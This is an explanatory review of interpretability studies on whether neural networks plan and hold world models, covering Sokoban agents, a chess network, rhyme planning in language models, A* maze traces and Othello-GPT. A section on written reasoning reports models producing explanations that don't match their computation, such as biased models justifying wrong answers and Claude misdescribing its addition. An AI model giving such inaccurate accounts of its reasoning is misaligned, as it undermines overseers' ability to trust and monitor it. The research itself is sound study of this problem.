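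In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how another DRC network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, constructs its plan. They examined the network's 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) one at a time, without using probes. Each channel holds one number per square. In 59 of the channels, which they call *path channels*, a high value at a square mostly means that the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there.

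Deleting what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The difference isn't due only to the number of channels, because deleting 37 random path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent.

The plan starts when kernels that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels nearby. Other kernels then extend each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels that extend a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight on. At obstacles the path channels take negative values. The same kernels spread these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. If two directions are active at one square, each suppresses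 the other until only the stronger one remains. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active.

This account also explains how the network keeps some of its planned moves in order. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the first is over, and then the later push moves to a short-term channel.

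The erasing of blocked paths is better evidence of evaluation than the arrow drawings, because it shows a mechanism that rejects routes that don't work. But the evaluation is crude. The values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects box and target first. A definition that required the agent to compare the expected value of its options might exclude this, but it would be odd to exclude it for that reason alone, since breadth-first search doesn't calculate values either and finds the shortest solution because it reaches that one first.

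The circuit also shows why accurate probes can mislead. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's action in 86.3 per cent of attempts when they altered the channels for box movement directly, and in 82.5 per cent when they used a probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The probes had weighted both the path channels and others that merely correlated with them.

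Understanding the circuit gave the researchers some control over it. When they made the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, 16 times the area of the boards it had trained on. The explanation is partial because they found no clear role for 21 of the channels, but they found the same main mechanisms in four separately trained networks.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

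Both Sokoban networks are small and store information about each square in its own place, which makes plans easy to find. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a larger network, built to win games rather than for research. It comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. They removed the search and kept the network, which looks at one position and proposes a move. The network learned by imitating the results of earlier searches, so planning during training certainly shaped its moves. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether it also looks ahead when it chooses a move.

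The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied the activity for one square from the changed board into the network's processing of the original, a method called *activation patching*.

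Patching the square of the player's second move in a middle layer had an effect equivalent to reducing the chance of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's square and the square that had changed, patching the most important other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. The researchers also found a component that often passes information from the second move's square back to the first's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection had an effect at least equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

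These results concern a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network is split about evenly between two first moves. Patching the square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it weighs the lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was barely detectable.

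The network can also find the winning move and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each of the network's 15 layers would choose, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle or late layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was working in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

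These puzzles complicate the condition that plans must influence behaviour. In one, cutting the connection between the two moves lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so the look-ahead influenced the output without determining it. An evaluator therefore has to say how much influence is enough. The finding also means that a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead, and that finding a look-ahead circuit doesn't guarantee that the network acts on it.

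### Is look-ahead planning?

A network can predict future moves without planning. Suppose it has learned a common pattern in which a knight sacrifice opens a line for the rook. It could predict both moves from that pattern without checking that the rook's move works in this position. Cruz leaves open whether the chess network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. The component that passes information back from later moves responds to certain patterns in the squares that moves share, wherever in the sequence they occur, which is compatible with either interpretation.

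Under Bush and colleagues' definition, the missing part is evaluation. This depends on whether the network would have rejected the line if it had failed. It doesn't require comparing several lines, because a player who sees a forced checkmate has no reason to consider anything else. The changed boards provide some evidence of evaluation, since small alterations that hardly affect the weaker network do change the stronger one's choice. But the researchers selected alterations with that effect, so the results show only that the network sometimes detects when a line stops working, not that it does so reliably.

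The case for planning is stronger for the Sokoban networks than for the chess network. In Sokoban, researchers have found the plans, a mechanism that removes blocked routes, and interventions that steer the agent through a whole level. In chess, they have good evidence that future moves affect the current one and some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, but no account of how it does so. Neither network works as people do. The Sokoban agent extends several paths at once from both ends, whereas the brain, as Mattar and Lengyel describe it, considers options selectively and one at a time.

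### When nobody knows what to look for

All of these studies depended on a good guess about what the network represents. Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent would store its plan square by square, in a form that a linear probe could read. Jenner and colleagues needed puzzles with a known best line, and they note that look-ahead along some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing that line.

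A failed probe is weak evidence against planning. If Bush and colleagues had tested only for which action the agent would take at each future step, they would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan, when it was storing its plan in another form.

The researchers found similar signs of planning in other networks. A more ordinary image-processing network, with no memory between moves, also learned Sokoban and seemed to build its plan from one layer to the next. They were best able to make it push a box along the long route by altering its earliest layers, although their probes were more accurate in later ones. The best place to read a plan therefore need not be the best place to change it. For the video game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they suggest probing for the bricks the agent expects to remove with its next ten hits. But they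 concede that an agent may not tie its plans to places on a screen, and that linear probes may be too simple for some networks. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

More powerful probes could find plans encoded in forms that simpler probes miss, but they might also compute the plan themselves instead of reading it from the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by making its probe predict every step of the plan at once. A probe that predicted one step at a time could use its earlier predictions to compute the later ones.

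Planning is harder to identify in language models than in game-playing networks, because text has no board and the future output might be anything from a single word to the structure of an argument. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about later output that a model contains from information it uses. It found through activation patching that only one of the models it tested, Gemma-3-27B, had information about later output at a site where it affected what the model went on to write.

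## Do language models plan internally, and do their written steps show it?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. This training also rewards preparation for later tokens, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, even though its focus on the next token may make planning seem doubtful.

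### How next-token training can reward preparation

As a transformer processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each position, and later positions can read the hidden states of earlier ones. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions, ℓ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position *i*, the adjustment depends on

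Σ over *i* of Σ over *j* ≥ *i* of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with *j* = *i* reward the network for predicting the next token well. The terms with *j* > *i* reward it for computing something at position *i* that reduces its errors at later positions. A text of three tokens has three terms of each kind.

A hidden state can contain information that helps later for two reasons. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In what Wu and colleagues call *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help later too. For example, a model processing "she opened her umbrella because" may represent rain in order to predict the next word, and the same representation may be useful ten words later.

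To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks by deleting the terms with *j* > *i*. A myopic network can still read its earlier hidden states, but its training never rewards it for storing anything there for later use. If it performs as well as an ordinary network, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary network's performance.

They were not enough on an artificial task. At each position the network received a random number *x*. It usually had to repeat the number, but with probability *p* it had to add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers instead. Computing each sine as its number arrives makes the sums easy, although it doesn't help with the current answer. Ordinary networks learned to do this even with *p* at 0.01, when each sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. The ordinary networks' error was at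 most 0.096, while the myopic networks' was between 0.97 and 1.26.

English text gave a different result. For a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training raised the error more in the larger ones. Those models had already been through ordinary training, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the GPT-2-sized network.

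The pre-caching experiments remove one objection to planning in language models, but pre-caching is not yet planning, because a network that computes a sine early isn't choosing steps towards a goal. To plan its text, a model would have to represent something it is going to write and choose earlier words to suit it.

Another objection, made by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues in 2024, is that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) answers that simpler, heuristic planning is still possible. People are often bad at planning in general, yet they plan ahead when they speak. Writing a rhyming line doesn't take much planning either, which makes it a convenient test.

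### The rabbit at the end of the line

Maar and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, but it could also have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

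The researchers split the model's internal activity into *features*, components that each tend to respond to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of the first line had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", the line tended to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at other positions had no effect on the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The words earlier in the line changed as well. A line about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant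 green".

The "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. This is the best evidence of planning in the study because it connects the ending to a choice the model made three words earlier.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

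### Two definitions of planning in text

The couplet study prompted attempts to say exactly what a language model must do to count as planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, look for a feature at an earlier position that meets two conditions. The first is *future-token encoding*. When the researchers convert the feature into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, a word the model writes later must be among the highest.

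To test their second condition, *precursor influence*, they weaken the feature and let the model write the rest again. The token whose prediction they are studying has to change, as does at least one token between it and the later word, and the later word has to disappear. They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later word only immediately before the model writes it. They leave a case undecided if the later word was already in the prompt or weakening the feature turns the output into nonsense.

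Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also set two conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The first is *forward planning*, in which an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later. The second is *backward planning*, in which the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to the word or concept and make it fit.

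They argue that decoding a future token from a model's activity isn't enough to show planning. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, the sequence is so predictable that a probe could probably read several future numbers from the model's hidden states, but continuing the sequence takes no planning. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

Even a representation that causes a later word may not be a plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and it may not write "Austin" without that representation. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation affects the later word (forward planning) without affecting the word that leads up to it (backward planning).

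Claude's couplet passes both tests, though the result of the first depends on which word the evaluator examines. Suppressing "rabbit" removed that word, changed "like" to "a" and changed the words that followed, but left "His hunger was" unchanged. Nainani and colleagues require the word under study to change, so the model passes their test at "like" but not at "His". Their method examines each word in turn, so by their definition the model is planning "rabbit" when it writes "like". It is also planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the "rabbit" feature causes both "rabbit" and "like", which starts a comparison that an animal can complete.

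Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and it wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that met both their conditions for any word in the line. Features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab", "must") combined to produce "habit", and the features that promoted the word had an effect only at the last step. On this evidence, Gemma also fails the forward-planning condition. Both models wrote an acceptable couplet, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which one had planned it.

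Nainani and colleagues require only that the words in between change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require them to suit the planned word. Read literally, the definition from Nainani and colleagues also excludes the shortest plans, although they say their criteria work at any distance. For example, if a model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", there is no token between the two that could change.

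Bush and colleagues' definition requires the model to evaluate its plan by predicting consequences, but neither of these definitions does. When Claude wrote its couplet, two candidate words were active and it used one of them, but the experiments don't show that it predicted how the line would turn out with each word.

### Planning in code and grammar

Nainani and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests) could solve. They could classify 24 of the tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the part of the command that specifies what to sort by. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the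 program failed its test.

The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In some of the six it failed, it still planned, but towards the wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. But the sample is small, and they had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, which gave that model an advantage.

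Another case shows that a feature can meet both conditions without being a plan. The task was to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, whose formula contains the factor (*n* + 2). Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. After a short introduction, the task description apparently opens with "Write a function to find", so "find" comes before the words that name the problem. A language model processes text from left to right, so the feature's activity at "find" couldn't depend on which formula the task would require. The feature may have affected the program for some other reason, such as helping the model handle numbers.

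Hanna and Ameisen started with simpler tasks, using five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

In the largest model, an "accountant" feature activated others that promoted "an". Turning such planning features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Making them five times as strong corrected some failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker. This suggests that the "accountant" feature works mostly through other features, rather than promoting "an" directly because the words often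 occur together. The model showed similar planning when it picked "is" over "are" in "there is 1 dog left". That seems unlikely to be explained by another possibility they considered, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit.

Evidence of planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the right rhyme without intervention. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it was no more likely to produce it after the new words than after the original ones.

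The two definitions could disagree here, because the middle of the line changed, as Nainani and colleagues require, but not in a way that suited the ending. The disagreement isn't certain, because the Qwen features represented sounds, such as a vowel or a final consonant, and might not have encoded one particular future word.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the models mostly retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second, prompted by features that mark the end of a line of verse. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word a little earlier, such as one for "night" before it wrote "in the night". They describe this as possible local planning, over a phrase rather than a whole line.

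Maar and colleagues used a similar definition but reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan implicitly. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average hidden state for lines with the second rhyme, subtracted its average for lines with the first, and added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state at one position. In all but the weakest models, this produced the second rhyme about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering.

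To test for backward planning, they gave each model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and asked it to finish the line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. That suggests the earlier words led towards the rhyme, but shared subject matter could produce the same result. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, and a line about stars may end in "light" even if the model never planned the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter because it measures whether changing the planned rhyme produces words that suit the new one better.

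Maar and colleagues also count it as evidence of planning if a change at the last word of the first line alters the rhyme. But the model may simply be rhyming with a different word, much as it would if someone had edited the prompt.

### Information at the line break that most models don't use

*Where's the Plan?* separates these possibilities by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. It covers models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word, on average eight tokens ahead, much better than probes at later positions did. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. All three families would count as planning if being able to decode a later word were enough to show it.

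The paper then used activation patching, the method from the chess study. The first line of one prompt ended in "fright" and that of another in "fear". The researchers copied the activity at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activity in every layer at once.

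| Model | Copying at the last word | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. The other models kept reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although the line break contained it too. Perhaps the line break contained the rhyme only because the model had attended to the word just before it, and nothing later depended on that copy.

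In Gemma-3-27B, copying a single layer worked best at the last word up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, it worked at the line break, with a peak of 63 per cent. Five *attention heads*, the components that carry information between positions, accounted for most of the transfer. Replacing the output of the network's other main components, its feed-forward layers, at the line break had no effect. Nainani and colleagues' search used only features from feed-forward layers, so it could have missed some plans if attention also carries them in Gemma-2-2B.

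The result doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The information at the line break might be an instruction to rhyme with "fear", stored in a new place, rather than a word the model has already chosen. The copying experiment measured whether the last word changed, but not whether the words before it prepared for the new rhyme. It used only five pairs of prompts, and success at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. The other models showed no effect at the line break, but they might still form a plan later in the line, like the one for "in the night".

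### Models trained on the wrong steps

Many current models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and these often look like a person working through a problem. DeepSeek-R1's developers highlighted a point where the reasoning model wrote "aha", as if it had just realised something. It is hard to check whether such text describes the computation that produced the answer, even though it looks like a direct record of planning that can be read without probes.

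In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues used steps that a program could check. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training examples gave a *trace*, a record of how the A\* search algorithm had solved the maze.

A\* repeatedly explores the open cell with the lowest value of *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A cell six steps from the start, with the goal four columns and five rows away, has *f* = 6 + 9 = 15. The trace records each cell A\* adds to its list and each cell it explores. The researchers' checker replays the trace and rejects it if any step is illegal, such as one that enters a wall.

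After training on 500,000 mazes with correct traces, one model solved 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7 per cent of its correct paths followed a valid trace. It seemed to solve mazes by writing out an A\* search. The link between valid traces and correct paths was weaker on harder mazes. Another model, trained on 50,000 mazes, solved only 16.2 per cent of the hardest group, and nearly half of those correct paths followed an invalid trace. However, one bad step invalidates a trace thousands of tokens long, and a trace with a single error could still have helped.

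In the main experiment, the researchers swapped the traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The final paths stayed correct. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved. Branching mazes have no loops, random-wall mazes have walls in random cells, and caves have open chambers.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Branching mazes | Random-wall mazes | Caves |
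|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Branching | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, but they mostly did as well as the others or better. A reader would see what looked like a careful search, followed by a correct path that the search hadn't found.

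Swapping a small share of the traces for the other kind lowered accuracy, but swapping more eventually raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more for the model's accuracy than meaning does.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers even more. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved from solving 56.2 per cent of such mazes to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

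A longer trace also did not reliably mean a harder problem. When a model was trained on branching mazes, the length of its traces closely followed the length of the A\* search on similar mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not on random-wall mazes (0.02). When the researchers removed all the walls, the model solved 5 of 100 problems and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

### What written steps can and can't show

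The same experiments provide some evidence that written steps matter. A model trained without traces solved 10 per cent of branching mazes, compared with about 80 per cent for models trained with either kind of trace. Training a model to write something before its answer clearly helped, even when the text had nothing to do with the maze.

One possible reason is that extra tokens allow extra computation. In a transformer, the last layer's output at one position can reach the first layer at the next position only through the token the model writes. A calculation with more successive stages than the network has layers must therefore pass some information through the text. In multiplication experiments, Wu and colleagues also found signs that a network can use meaningless filler tokens to prepare results for later. Neither point implies that the model uses the tokens in the way a reader would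 understand them.

Valmeekam and colleagues say that intermediate tokens can have a meaning that people understand, but don't need one. The swapped traces support this, because they show that a model can benefit from writing steps that aren't meaningful, but they leave open whether a model that writes meaningful steps uses them. The models trained on correct traces may have relied on them, at least on familiar mazes. A more direct test would be to change one step in a trace and check whether the path changes to match.

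Valmeekam and colleagues go further and advise against relying on written reasoning to monitor models for safety. They are right that such reasoning needs checking before anyone relies on it, but their experiments are weak evidence about large reasoning models because they deliberately trained their small models to write irrelevant steps. They report largely similar results from fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters, but that model learned from the same kinds of maze trace. A model trained on ordinary explanations has had much more opportunity to learn steps that bear on the answer.

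There is also evidence that models trained on ordinary text can write misleading explanations. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Maar and colleagues count this as implicit planning, because a model must already represent the answer to write reasoning that leads to it. In such cases, the written steps describe a different plan and leave out the model's plan to reach a certain answer.

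The Anthropic researchers found a simpler mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned the explanation from them. The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the example is weaker evidence about steps that a model writes beforehand.

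Human-looking steps are weak evidence that a model works as a person does, because it can learn to write them without going through the process they describe. They aren't evidence against planning either. An evaluator can test whether the language model in the block puzzle uses its sentence "once C is on the table, A is clear" by replacing it with "once C is on the table, B is stuck" and letting the model continue. If the model then avoids moving B, the written prediction affects its choices, and the model is using the text to plan. If it moves B anyway, it may not have used the text, or it may have detected the error by checking the arrangement of the blocks.

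## What does it take to have a world model?

The sentence "once C is on the table, A is clear" expresses a small part of a world model, because it describes how one arrangement of blocks follows from another. Some AI systems have a world model by design. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber divided an agent into a large network that learned to predict the environment and a small controller that learned to act using it. Anyone who wanted to examine the agent's world model could therefore look in the large network.

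Most language models have no such part, so researchers have to infer whether they have a world model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 works and has not yet been peer reviewed. It says that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves an agent's performance.

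Most studies of trained networks use one of four definitions of a world model. Suppose there are five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a system reads or chooses moves, either L (one room left) or R (one room right). Every sequence of moves starts in room 1. L is illegal in room 1, and so is R in room 5.

| A system has a world model if... | Test | In the five-room corridor |
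|---|---|---|
| it represents the current state and uses it | Read the state from the network's activations, change it, and see whether the output changes to match | After RR, a probe reads "room 3". When researchers change this to "room 1", the network stops predicting L |
| it distinguishes the right states | Compare the continuations it accepts after different sequences | It accepts LL after RR but not after R |
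| it uses those states when it learns a new task | Train it on a few examples and see how it generalises | After learning that RR leads to a blue room, it predicts that RRRL does too |
| its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment works | Work out the effects of actions from its choices between goals | If the doors sometimes stick, its choices show how often R succeeds |

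Only the definition in the top row is mechanistic. The other three concern what a system does, though testing for reuse on new tasks requires training it further.

### A board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules.

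One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Another learned from about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

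They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer of the network trained on random games, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Still, the more powerful probes might have done some of the computation needed to reconstruct the board.

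Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the code for "black" reverses with every move and a linear probe can't learn it. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes for colour.

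To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, whereas predictions for the original board would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, so the network can't have memorised its legal moves. The average there was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding one of their probes' directions to the activations.

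Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense that it represents the state of the board and uses that representation. Later work supports this but also shows that the board representation doesn't fully explain the network's decisions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) also found a linear code that affects the network's decisions, and reported that the effect depends on the layer and on the network's complexity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned very similar features of the board.

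However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

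### Distinguishing the right states

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a corridor of 1,000 rooms, a program that always allows both left and right is correct in 998 of them, even though it keeps no record of where it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a version of Connect-4 in which each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move from more than 99 per cent of positions.

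Their alternative tests apply to any environment that can be described as a *finite automaton*, a fixed set of states with rules for which state each move leads to. The tests rely on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that once duplicate states have been merged, for any two remaining states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other.

In the five-room corridor, a test that examines only the next move can't tell room 2 from room 3, because both L and R are legal in each. Telling them apart takes a sequence of at least two moves, such as LL, which leads from room 3 to room 1 but runs into the wall from room 2.

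The *compression* test uses pairs of sequences that end in the same state, such as RR and RRRL. The network should accept exactly the same continuations after both. If it accepts even one continuation after RR but not after RRRL, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.

The *distinction* test uses pairs of sequences that end in different states, such as RR and R. Some continuations, such as LL, are valid after only one of the two sequences. Recall is the share of the shortest such continuations that the network also accepts after that sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences the network makes between the two sequences that are real. Since a transformer gives every continuation some probability, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each token in it had a probability above 1 per cent.

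Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They converted routes between the rides' start and end points into directions such as "north" and "east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

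To test the networks on detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one and let the network continue. They made sure a route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
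|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random walks completed 97 per cent of its routes even when the chance was 50 per cent.

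The better distinction scores may not be the only reason for this difference, because random walks are full of turns that look like detours. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the network trained on altered lengths had the same 1.5 billion parameters and did worst. The random-walk network also did well despite its compression score of 0.50. Treating one intersection as two may do little harm if the network predicts the legal turns in both cases, but confusing two intersections can make it choose a street that doesn't exist.

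The random-walk network also shows that a system can pass one test and fail another. A probe finds the network's current intersection 99 per cent of the time, yet the network fails the compression test about half the time. A network in the corridor could do the same. Suppose its activations encode "room 3, reached from the left" after RR, and "room 3, reached from the right" after RRRL. A probe trained to find the room would output "room 3" in both cases. But if the part of the network that predicts moves also responds to the direction of arrival, it may accept RR as a continuation in one case and reject it in the other.

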